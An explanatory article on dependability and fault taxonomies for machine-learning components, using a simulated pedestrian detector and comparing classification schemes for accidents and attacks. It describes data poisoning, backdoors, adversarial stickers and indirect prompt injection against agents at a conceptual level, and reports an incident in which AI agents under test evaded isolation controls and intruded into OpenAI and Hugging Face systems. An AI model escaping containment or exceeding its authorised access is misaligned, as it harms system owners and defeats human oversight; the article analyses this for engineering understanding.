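# Accidental faults and deliberate attacks in machine-learning components: fault types, testing, monitoring and assurance

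## What does dependability mean for a learned component?

In computer engineering, dependability is a system's ability to keep the frequency and severity of its service failures within acceptable limits. Engineers developed the concept for hardware and hand-written software. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A learned component can fail by accident, because it meets an unfamiliar input, someone mislabelled a training image, or a bit flipped in memory. It can also fail because someone attacked it. A method that protects well against accidents may do little against an attacker.

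In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, a system that looks for pedestrians in images from a car's forward camera and can trigger the brakes. They also publish its code, data and safety argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle, but the design is concrete enough to reason about. When a radar detects an object ahead, a small program computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the program passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which reports whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check for absurdities such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

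The system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something else, such as an animal or a traffic cone, an error the developers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, because the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do nothing about a sudden full stop.

### The definitions of 2004

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. It defines a system's *service* as the system's behaviour as its user perceives it. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system is intended to do. A service failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

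The paper gives two definitions of dependability. The original one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It asks for reasons: a detector that has so far missed nobody is not dependable in this sense until someone can show why that should continue. The alternative definition, the one about failures more frequent or more severe than acceptable, supplies a pass mark. Systems usually do fail at some point, and people need a way to decide whether a system that sometimes fails still counts as dependable. For the detector, somebody has to write down how many missed pedestrians and how many ghost brakings are tolerable, in what traffic, and against which classes of fault. (That document can be wrong too. Its writers may simply forget a class of fault.)

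Dependability covers five attributes:

- *Availability* is readiness for correct service. A detector that switches itself off in low sun is unavailable for that time.
- *Reliability* is continuity of correct service, for instance how far the car drives between one wrong braking decision and the next.
- *Safety* is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A miss that the driver corrects counts against reliability and leaves safety intact.
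- *Integrity* is the absence of improper alterations: the weights in the car's memory are still the ones the manufacturer released.
- *Maintainability* is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications, which for a learned component largely means retraining.

These can conflict. Switching off in low sun may prevent ghost braking, and it costs availability.

Security overlaps with this list. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a composite of availability and integrity, which are already dependability attributes, and confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. In the context of security, they take "improper" alterations to mean unauthorised ones. An altered weight file violates integrity whether radiation or an intruder altered it. Engineering projects often handle security and dependability separately. Borg and colleagues gave security low priority in SMIRK because ISO 21448,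 the automotive safety standard that shaped their process, excludes deliberate attacks.

### From fault to failure

In the 2004 scheme, an *error* is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

*PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, mentions that detection algorithms ignore skateboarders because they move faster than the pedestrians in the training data. If the example car has this weakness, the gap in the data is a fault introduced during development. The fault is dormant until someone on a skateboard crosses the road, and then it becomes active. The software computes too low a score for "pedestrian", and this wrong internal value is the error. Because the score stays under the threshold, the detector reports no pedestrian,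 which is a failure of the detector. For the braking software, which takes the report as its input, the detector's failure is an external fault, and the chain of fault, error and failure starts again there. The car as a whole fails only if it then drives on when it should have braked.

Many errors never cause a system failure, because a redundant part may catch them or the system may never use the wrong value. In SMIRK, the hand-written rules and the comparison with the training data are applied only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so they can prevent braking for a pedestrian who isn't there but cannot detect one the network missed.

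Errors also pass from one component to another, so they can easily be blamed on the wrong component. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) presents a statistical model of the software in automated vehicles that separates primary errors, which originate in a module, from propagated errors, which arrive from upstream. In its example, a poor image leads to a wrong detection, which leads to a wrong position estimate.

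Attacks enter the chain through *vulnerabilities*, which are internal faults that let an external fault do harm. Suppose the network's score for "pedestrian" drops sharply whenever a certain printed pattern appears on a jacket. That sensitivity is the internal fault. An attacker who prints the pattern supplies the external fault, and so does a fashion designer who happens to use it. Avižienis and colleagues similarly compare an intrusion attempt to a physical disturbance that enters hardware through missing shielding. Their classification of faults separates the attacker from the designer by objective, malicious or not, but both can cause the same error and the same missed pedestrian.

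### Four means

Avižienis and colleagues divide the means of dealing with faults into four groups. Fault *prevention* keeps faults out, for example through careful labelling and control over who can access the training data. Fault *tolerance* avoids failures despite faults. Fault *removal* reduces the number and severity of faults. Fault *forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often they will be activated and with what consequences. Prevention and tolerance provide the ability to deliver correct service, while removal and forecasting provide the grounds for trusting that ability, which the original definition requires when it says "justifiably".

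Most open questions about learned components fall under fault prevention, tolerance, removal or forecasting. Many of the development rules in standards and law aim at prevention. Runtime monitors, redundant detectors and protection against corrupted memory are forms of tolerance. Removal consists of verification, diagnosis and correction. Whether a mathematical proof can rule out failures is a question of verification, and whether an investigator can tell an accident from an attack is a question of diagnosis. Testing counts as removal when engineers use it to find faults, and as forecasting when they use the results to estimate how often the system will fail. How much reliability testing can demonstrate is therefore a forecasting question. Choosing whether to base assurance on the model or on the surrounding system involves choosing which of the four approaches to rely on most. Bloomfield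 and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, rely mainly on tolerance.

Fault forecasting is the part of dependability that is hardest to apply to attacks. Avižienis and colleagues reported in 2004 that the field considered it unfeasible, or not meaningful, to evaluate security against intentional faults, because there was no accepted basis for doing so in probability theory. Part of the difficulty is that a disturbance chosen by an attacker does more harm than a random one.

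### What training does to the definitions

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs on labelled images with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The result is a file of numbers that the network uses to produce an answer for any image, including images unlike anything in the training set. Borg and colleagues trained SMIRK's detector on three simulated figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. The data for the final check showed a woman in business dress, a child and a construction worker, and no line of code states what these six figures have in common.

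Definitions that compare service with a function are hard to apply when the function cannot be fully specified. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that rules capture human categories such as "pedestrian" only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. But a training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only its own members, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that without a complete specification, engineers cannot fully verify the component.

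Partial specifications remain possible, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) proposed that this standard, the main one for functional safety in cars, should accept them for functions that involve perception. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a partial specification could contain for pedestrians: pose, extent, motion and activity, along with lighting, occlusion and clothing, and for each scenario a detection range and bounds on uncertainty and timing. SMIRK's requirements are partial. They require detection of pedestrians of any size or appearance, without defining a pedestrian, and cover only upright people. A detector that misses someone lying in the road can still meet them. On a real road, that miss would still be a failure under the 2004 definitions, which define failure relative to the function rather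 than its written specification, and the fault would be in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and learned perception is likely to produce many disputable cases.

A wrong output need not trace back to a single defect. A developer can often find the faulty line in a conventional program, but when a learned model misses a pedestrian, the error results from all the weights together, and an investigator may find correct code, healthy hardware and accurate labels. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, observe that learned models typically keep a residual error rate on test data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that this fits badly with ISO 26262, which expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. Its example is a requirement to detect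 a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate that person with at most one metre of longitudinal error, which current perception systems cannot meet with probability 1.

The chain from fault to error to failure can still apply if we identify a fault earlier in development, such as a data set that was too narrow or a mistaken decision to rely on one camera. The definition of a fault as an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause allows this. But such a fault explains a rate of misses better than it explains any particular miss, and nobody can repair it the way a programmer repairs a line of code.

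### Rates, and the distribution behind them

So engineers judge the component by rates. Mohseni and colleagues write the error of a model $h$ as

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y],$$

the probability that the model's answer $h(x)$ differs from the correct label $y$ when the image and its label come from a distribution $D$. Since $D$ is usually unknown, developers estimate $R(h)$ on $m$ test examples that they kept out of training. If the model gets $k$ of them wrong, the estimate is

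$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{k}{m}.$$

SMIRK's requirements take this form. The detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it may not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image of the five. The second requirement is there for a good reason. If a detector missed 7 per cent of images and the misses fell independently, it would miss a person five times in a row in about two sequences per million. But images a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same, so misses probably cluster. If they clustered completely, the person would be invisible for the whole half second in 7 sequences out of 100. (Even with independent misses, about 4 per cent of sequences would contain two or more, so a detector at the 7 per cent limit would break the second requirement.)

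A rate also means little until one knows which $D$ it refers to. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that a component will meet in use, and test results predict failures on the road only if the tests follow that profile. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this is demanding, because testers have to both know the profile accurately and sample from it accurately, and using the system "randomly" does neither. The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions under which the system is meant to operate. SMIRK's domain is deliberately tiny: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The profile describes how often different inputs occur within the domain, so two cars can share a domain and still have very different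 profiles, for example if only one of them passes a school every morning.

Borg and colleagues generated their images from a regular grid. For pedestrians crossing from the left, for example, they combined four walking speeds, seven angles and ten distances into 280 scenarios. Such a grid covers the domain evenly, but real pedestrians are not evenly distributed over angles and speeds, so the miss rate on the grid may differ from the miss rate on the road. An attacker departs from the profile altogether by printing, as often as they like, a pattern that cars would almost never meet by chance.

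Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and evidence. Average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability and does not support a reliability claim on its own.

### Words that change meaning between fields

Dependability engineers regard "trustworthiness" as a synonym of "dependability" and safety as one part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI researchers tend to use "safety" for everything they want from a system, and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it. Mohseni and colleagues reserve safety for the system as a whole and define the dependability of a learned model as its ability to minimise prediction error at test time. This definition is much narrower than the 2004 concept because it leaves out the severity of failures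 and any acceptable limit on them. A detector with an excellent average could still concentrate its misses on children. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, stay closer to the older usage. They treat reliability as a property of the component and hold that safety is largely meaningful in the context of a system.

"Safety" and "security" also need to be distinguished. As a rough rule, Bloomfield and Rushby say that dependability concerns the system's impact on its environment, and security the environment's impact on the system. Zhao (2026) applies the same rule to safety and security in *此安全非彼安全*, which proposes separating the two terms in Chinese, where one word has long covered both. A vehicle's perception system can create a safety risk through limited performance, even without a random hardware fault, and a security risk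 through poisoned data.

The word "error" causes the most confusion because sources define it differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. The error therefore comes before the fault, the reverse of the order in the 2004 scheme. Asaadi and colleagues define an error as the difference between a component's output and the required output, which becomes a failure only if, for example, it exceeds a set bound. Machine-learning papers likewise call any wrong answer an error. By the 2004 definitions, a detector that misses a pedestrian has already failed, so the 7 per cent in SMIRK's requirements is a limit on component failures.

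## What kinds of fault are there, and where do attacks fit?

By the 2004 definitions, a labelling slip, a cosmic ray and a printed pattern on a jacket can all be faults, since each can cause an error. To sort such a mixed collection, Avižienis and colleagues ask eight questions about every fault, each with two possible answers:

- *Phase of creation*: did the fault arise during development or during operation?
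- *System boundary*: does it lie inside the system or outside?
- *Cause*: did nature produce it, or a person?
- *Dimension*: does it concern hardware or software? (Software includes data.)
- *Objective*: did someone want to do harm?
- *Intent*: did someone make a decision that turned out to be wrong, or a mistake they were unaware of?
- *Capability*: was it an accident, or did the person lack the competence for the job?
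- *Persistence*: does the fault stay, or does it pass?

Avižienis and colleagues call these eight questions viewpoints. With two possible answers to each, there are 2⁸ = 256 conceivable combinations, but most of them make no sense. For example, a cosmic ray has no objective, intent or professional competence. The researchers judged 31 combinations likely and left room for more. By their numbering, five of the 31 are natural, twenty are human-made without malice, and six are malicious.

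The 31 fault classes fall into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults (those that affect hardware) and interaction faults (those that reach the system from outside while it is in use). The six malicious classes are spread across all three groups. For example, a hidden circuit that a saboteur adds to a chip at the factory is both a development fault and a physical fault, and an intruder's exploit is an interaction fault. Most attacks differ from a similar accidental fault in only one or two of the eight answers.

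The number of classes also doesn't show how often each occurs. The conference slides *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, reproduce a 2003 Ernst & Young survey in which 81 per cent of faults were non-malicious and 19 per cent were malicious. Those figures come from company IT of that period, so they aren't a suitable base rate for pedestrian detectors.

### Deliberate without malice

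A fault is malicious if someone introduces it in order to harm the system during its use. Avižienis and colleagues list three goals for such faults: to disrupt or halt the service, to access confidential information, or to modify the system improperly.

Whether a fault is deliberate is separate from whether it is malicious. A non-deliberate fault comes from a mistake, an unintended action that the person is unaware of. For example, an annotator working on the detector's training images might click "traffic cone" where there is a child. A deliberate fault comes from a bad decision, where the person meant to do what they did but it was wrong. For example, a manager on the same project who wishes nobody any harm might leave out images taken at dusk because collecting them costs too much, and the car then drives at dusk.

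Most deliberate development faults without malice result from trade-offs like this one, made for performance, convenience or money. In operation, people commit deliberate faults without malice when they improvise in an unforeseen situation, or when they knowingly break a procedure without realising what may follow. For example, a mechanic might disable the detector's check against its training data because the check keeps rejecting images. Such decisions are hard to catch in advance because they look reasonable to the person who makes them, and often no one recognises the fault until a failure occurs. They also matter for security, because a decision to save money on protection can leave a vulnerability that an attacker later uses.

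The capability viewpoint was new in 2004. Engineers usually call every fault without malice accidental, but Avižienis and colleagues objected that this hides the fact that some very harmful mistakes and decisions come from people who lack the competence for the work they took on. Their scheme therefore uses "accidental" more narrowly and makes "incompetence" a separate category. They also apply the term to organisations, citing the failed development of the Advanced Automation System, a replacement for the ageing American air traffic control system, which wasted 1.5 billion dollars. They offer no test for incompetence, but they expect a board of inquiry or a court to judge this in cases where people have died or lost a great deal of money.

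The paper treats intent and capability as inapplicable to malicious faults, whereas the slides mark malicious faults as deliberate. The difference matters little, because anyone who sets out to do harm acts deliberately. But people can also act deliberately without meaning harm, so a safety analysis that has only the headings "mistakes" and "attacks" has no place for the manager's decision about dusk.

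### Eight faults in one table

The table applies the scheme to eight faults that can affect a learned component. Seven could occur in the example car. The last concerns a language model, a system that is trained on text and answers or acts on written requests. The table has no columns for intent and capability because they apply only to the mislabelled image.

| Fault | Phase and boundary | Cause | Dimension | Objective | Persistence | Nearest named class |
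|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training image | development, internal | human | software | not malicious | permanent | software flaw |
| Poisoned training image | development, internal | human | software | malicious | permanent | malicious logic |
| Fog in front of the camera | operation, external | natural | hardware | none | transient | physical interference |
| Adversarial sticker | operation, external | human | software | malicious | transient | intrusion attempt |
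| Bit flip from a cosmic ray | operation, external | natural | hardware | none | transient | physical interference |
| Bit flip induced by an attacker | operation, external | human | hardware | malicious | transient | intrusion attempt |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model | development, internal | human | software | malicious | permanent | malicious logic |
| Instruction hidden in a document | operation, external | human | software | malicious | transient | intrusion attempt |

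The first two rows differ in only one viewpoint, the objective, which is what the person responsible wanted. An annotator's mistake and a poisoning attack can leave the same image with the same wrong label, and training will then produce the same weights from it. The file doesn't record the person's objective.

The two bit flips differ more, because they have different causes as well as different objectives. Avižienis and colleagues give an example of the induced kind, in which someone heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it produces errors that let software break the security rules. They class this as an external, human-made, malicious hardware fault.

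Several cells are judgement calls. The scheme treats natural faults as hardware faults, which fits fog badly because the camera works and accurately records a foggy road. The closest match is noise that enters through an input line. One could also argue that fog is not a fault at all, and its class then depends on how engineers define the car's operational design domain. If the domain includes fog, the detector should handle it, and the fault lies in the training set that lacked it. If the domain excludes fog, as SMIRK's does by specifying clear daylight, fog is an external disturbance, and someone has to explain why the car was driving in it.

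The sticker's classification is similarly doubtful. It is a physical object, but the table lists it under "software" because it affects only the data, not the hardware. "Malicious logic" is also a loose label for a poisoned photograph, since the term was meant for pieces of code such as Trojan horses and logic bombs.

Attacks often consist of more than one fault, and different people can be responsible for each. The hidden instruction works only if the language model fails to separate the text it should process from the instructions it should follow. That weakness is an internal development fault that presumably no developer wanted. The downloaded model involves two parties in development alone. Somebody maliciously planted the backdoor, and the carmaker decided to use a file from the internet without checking it. The carmaker's decision is a deliberate but non-malicious fault, and one that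 the carmaker can address.

### Schemes made for machine learning

The 2004 scheme covers everything from logic gates to networks with human operators. Because it is so broad, it has no categories for what happens during training. Machine-learning researchers have since built their own classifications, each for a particular group of readers.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers both accidents and attacks, and is written for software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintended ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The intentional failures include altered inputs, poisoned training data, physical adversarial objects, backdoors, and several ways of stealing a model or its training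 data. For each attack, the paper records whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker must know, and whether the attacker violates access rights in the traditional sense.

According to the later paper, the attacker does not exceed any access rights in seven of the eleven cases. Someone who holds a patterned sign in front of a camera has used the system as any member of the public may. In one of the paper's poisoning examples, researchers added malicious samples that made up 8 per cent of a medical data set, and the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin changed by about 75 per cent for half the patients. Adding such samples requires no break-in if the data set accepts contributions. The intrusion attempts in the 2004 paper are different because they involve people exceeding their rights, so the table's label for the sticker is somewhat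 loose. The remaining four attacks do involve a breach, in most cases by a party that the victim trusts. For downloaded models, the later paper reports a check of a public repository in which one file no longer matched the digital fingerprint its creators had published and 22 models had no fingerprint.

The six unintended failures are a more mixed list. *Common corruption*, which includes fog, describes an input. *Incomplete testing* describes a lapse during development, and *side effects* describes what a system does to its surroundings while it pursues a goal. The remaining three are distribution shift, naturally occurring inputs that a model gets wrong, and *reward hacking*, where a system trained by reward exploits a gap between the stated reward and what its designers wanted. The list has no entry for a labelling mistake or a bit flip caused by a cosmic ray. A bit flip also falls outside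 the definition of an unintended failure, because a corrupted computation is not formally correct.

Labelling mistakes are prominent in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019), which derives its categories from faults found in practice. The team read 1,059 items in which developers discussed or fixed problems with three popular programming frameworks: 477 discussions on Stack Overflow, and 271 issues and 311 code changes on GitHub. Only 149 of these items described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added another 226 instances. The taxonomy sorts the resulting 375 instances into 92 fault types in five groups: the model's structure, the format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the framework.

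The interviews raised problems with training data that rarely appeared in the online material. Wrong labels came up once online and twelve times in the interviews, while a shortage of training data came up fourteen times in the interviews and never online. Humbatova and colleagues find this unsurprising, since posting a question rarely solves such a problem. When they showed the categories to 21 other developers, 95 per cent had met faults in training data. Of those, 61 per cent called the faults critical and 78 per cent said finding and fixing them took great effort. All these figures are based on what small samples of people mentioned or remembered, so they can't be used to estimate how often such faults reach a finished product.

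The classification groups faults by root cause rather than effect, and it does not separate attacks from accidents. A poisoned image with a wrong label would count under "wrong labels for training data", as would an accidental mislabelling. That may be good enough for a developer cleaning up a data set. The classification deliberately excludes ordinary programming errors. Humbatova and colleagues also found no real fault that consisted of a change to a model's weights after training, so none of their 92 types covers either of the bit flips. Researchers who test fault-finding tools still use the list. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses it as the reference for naming what a repair changed, and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to sort the faults in two collections.

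*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the 2004 chain from fault to failure to explain how a cause leads to harm, which neither list does. A cause, such as limited training data or an unsuitable architecture, leaves an *insufficiency* in the trained model. When the input contains a *triggering condition*, the insufficiency leads to a wrong output. A failure follows only if later processing steps, such as plausibility checks, do not compensate. In the skateboarder example, the gap in the data is the cause, the model's weakness on fast-moving people is the insufficiency, and the skateboarder is the trigger.

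*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group of mostly aircraft, rail and car engineers, subdivides the first step. A model can be wrong because no setting of its weights comes close enough to the desired function, because the training data are only a sample and lead to the wrong setting, or because training stops before it reaches the best setting. The paper uses Laprie's definition of a fault from the 2004 tradition and states that it does not address cybersecurity.

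Burton's chain has room for an attack. A sticker can be a triggering condition just as fog can, and he mentions adversarial examples once, as something a robustness requirement may cover. But the room disappears when he moves from the chain to a criterion for accepting the system. Let $A(i)$ mean that an input $i$ meets the assumptions about the operating domain, and $G(i, M_S(i))$ that the system's output for it is safe. The ideal requirement covers every input:

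$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i)).$$

Nobody can show this for all possible images, so Burton, following ISO 21448, settles for a probability:

$$\Pr_{i \sim P}\left[\,G(i, M_S(i)) \mid A(i)\,\right] \geq AC,$$

where $P$ is the operational profile and $AC$ is the lowest acceptable level. If the assumptions $A$ do not exclude stickers, a single image with an effective sticker breaks the first condition. In the second it weighs next to nothing, because such images hardly occur in the profile. Hardware faults and bugs in the software that runs the model are also missing from his account. He leaves them to the older functional-safety standards.

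The most detailed classification of attacks is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results or extract private information. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the report adds misuse. An attacker may control the training data, the model's weights, the inputs the system receives in use or the source code, or may only be able to send queries.

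This classification separates cases that the 2004 scheme groups together. For instance, an attacker who plants a backdoor through training data must control both those data and the inputs in use, because the trigger has to be inserted in both. Some attackers who poison training images cannot choose the labels, and their images look correctly labelled to anyone who checks. The classification calls the instruction hidden in a document *indirect prompt injection* and lists it under availability, integrity and privacy, since a language model that follows a stranger's orders can harm any of the three. The danger is greater with *agents*, which are language models that can act, for example by browsing the web or typing commands into a computer.

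Vassilev and colleagues exclude mere inaccuracy and conventional attacks on the computers that a model runs on. That means none of these machine-learning schemes has a category for the cosmic ray, although the 2004 scheme does. An engineer who listed the detector's hazards using only the newer literature could miss the cosmic ray.

### An intruder without a malicious human

All these schemes assume that a person with a goal is behind every attack. No such person has come to light in an intrusion that took place in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company was testing for their cybersecurity skills, under reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and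 data sets. OpenAI attributes no malicious intent to the models and describes them as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reports. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write that company's analysis likewise concluded that the agent was not trying to break things. The title of Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) combines "accidental" and "attack", which the objective viewpoint treats as separate categories.

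The 2004 scheme fits OpenAI's side of the incident tolerably well, because it allows for several faults at once. The models' tendency to break out of their test environment is an internal development fault in software, human-made and non-malicious, in the same class as the gap in the pedestrian detector's training data. The infrastructure weaknesses that let them out are internal faults too. Running the tests with reduced safeguards was a decision, so if it counts as a fault, it is a deliberate one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's technical report, that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The scheme counts such omissions as human-made faults. Avižienis and colleagues would have an independent inquiry decide whether such omissions were accidents or incompetence.

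OpenAI also attributed the incident to more than one cause, calling it a failure of alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). The remedies in OpenAI's technical report (2026) reflect both causes: hardened infrastructure, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning, changes to training, and a more centralised response to incidents.

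There is less outside evidence about the development fault than about the intrusion. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, so the account of how it arose comes largely from OpenAI, which trained the models.

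For Hugging Face, OpenAI's failure is an external fault during operation, and the scheme has trouble classifying it. The fault is human-made, if only because people built and ran the agents and the alternative is a natural phenomenon. It concerns software, and it presumably needed some vulnerability on Hugging Face's side to succeed. All of this matches the 2004 description of an exploit. But no human wanted to do harm, and if the objective has to belong to a human, the intrusion counts as a non-malicious interaction fault, like an operator's typing mistake.

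One could try to attribute the objective to the agents themselves. Avižienis and colleagues allow that intruders may be "humans and other systems", though their example is malicious software, and the malice there is its writer's. Their wording also supports two readings of malice. They first define it as the aim of causing harm, which nobody has shown the agents had. They then list access to confidential information among the goals of malicious faults, and an agent can pursue that without intending harm. On the second reading, the agents could qualify as attackers.

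The machine-learning schemes do not settle the classification either. Siva Kumar and colleagues would probably class the event as an unintended failure on OpenAI's side, either a side effect or reward hacking. The event could have happened without any learned component failing at Hugging Face. The NIST classification covers adversaries who attack AI systems, but here AI systems attacked ordinary computers, and NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity.

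The problem seems to be that the objective viewpoint combines the wish to do harm, which matters for blame and perhaps for punishment, with the search for a weak point, which is what matters to a defender. The two used to occur together. The agents had no known wish to harm Hugging Face, but they found and exploited weaknesses much as a human intruder would. If Hugging Face followed the scheme strictly and planned for them as it plans for typing mistakes, it would build the wrong defences, because typing mistakes don't involve a search for another way in when the first is blocked.

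## Why does a chosen disturbance do more harm than a random one?

Engineers need different measurements for random disturbances and for a deliberate search for a weak point. Suppose the example detector correctly assigns the label $y$ to a pedestrian in an image $x$, and a disturbance $\delta$ then changes the image slightly. For random disturbances, engineers need the *average case*, which is the probability of a failure when $\delta$ comes from a distribution $Q$, such as camera sensor noise.

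$$R_{\text{avg}}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim Q}\left[h(x+\delta) \neq y\right]$$

Against an attacker they need the *worst case*, which depends on whether any disturbance in an allowed set $S$ causes a failure:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x) = \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x+\delta) \neq y\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the worst case is 1 if even one disturbance in $S$ makes the model wrong.

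A small average does not limit the worst case. Suppose one of a million equally likely disturbances makes the detector miss the pedestrian. The average is then one in a million, but the worst case is 1. A tester who tries 100,000 of them at random has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting the harmful one, while an attacker may be able to find it much faster than by random trial. However, if nothing in $S$ causes a failure and $Q$ only produces disturbances from $S$, the average is zero.

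The average is useful only if $Q$ is well chosen, and the worst case only if $S$ is. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines a *threat model* as a measure of how threatening a disturbance is, together with a threshold. $S$ is the set of disturbances whose measured threat is at or below that threshold. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of images for which its answer stays correct under every disturbance in $S$. Most research measures threat by the size of the disturbance. A typical threat model allows any change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, written 8/255.

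The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm, though. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip after four changes with the same maximum size, 240/255. The rose hip is still recognisable after noise, motion blur or altered colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into something else. Maximum size is also a poor way to describe a sticker on a jacket, which changes a few pixels a lot. High robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore not evidence that the detector can cope with stickers.

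### The distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use geometry to show how much an attacker gains by choosing the disturbance. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of $n$ = 150,528 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The *decision boundary* in that space separates the images that the model labels "pedestrian" from those it doesn't.

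Suppose for now that the boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the image. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the 150,528 values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number, also with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. The error rate under noise is therefore

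$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Take $\sigma = 0.1$, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and an error rate of 1 per cent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, the boundary lies at a distance of about 0.23. The noise itself is far longer, typically

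$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39.$$

Random changes of length 39 cause an error one time in a hundred, while a chosen change about 170 times shorter causes one every time. If the chosen change were spread evenly over the image, it would alter each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step, which nobody would see. Nearly all of a random change's length is in directions that don't affect the answer, whereas an attacker who knows the right direction can put the whole change into it.

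The advantage of a chosen disturbance over a random one grows with the number of dimensions. Ford and colleagues calculate it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, where each image has only 3,072 values. The typical noise has length 5.54, and the chosen change is about 24 times shorter. Reducing random errors doesn't help much, because cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.48.

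On this account, adversarial examples can be the nearest part of the same error region that random noise occasionally reaches farther from the original input, so they need no special explanation.

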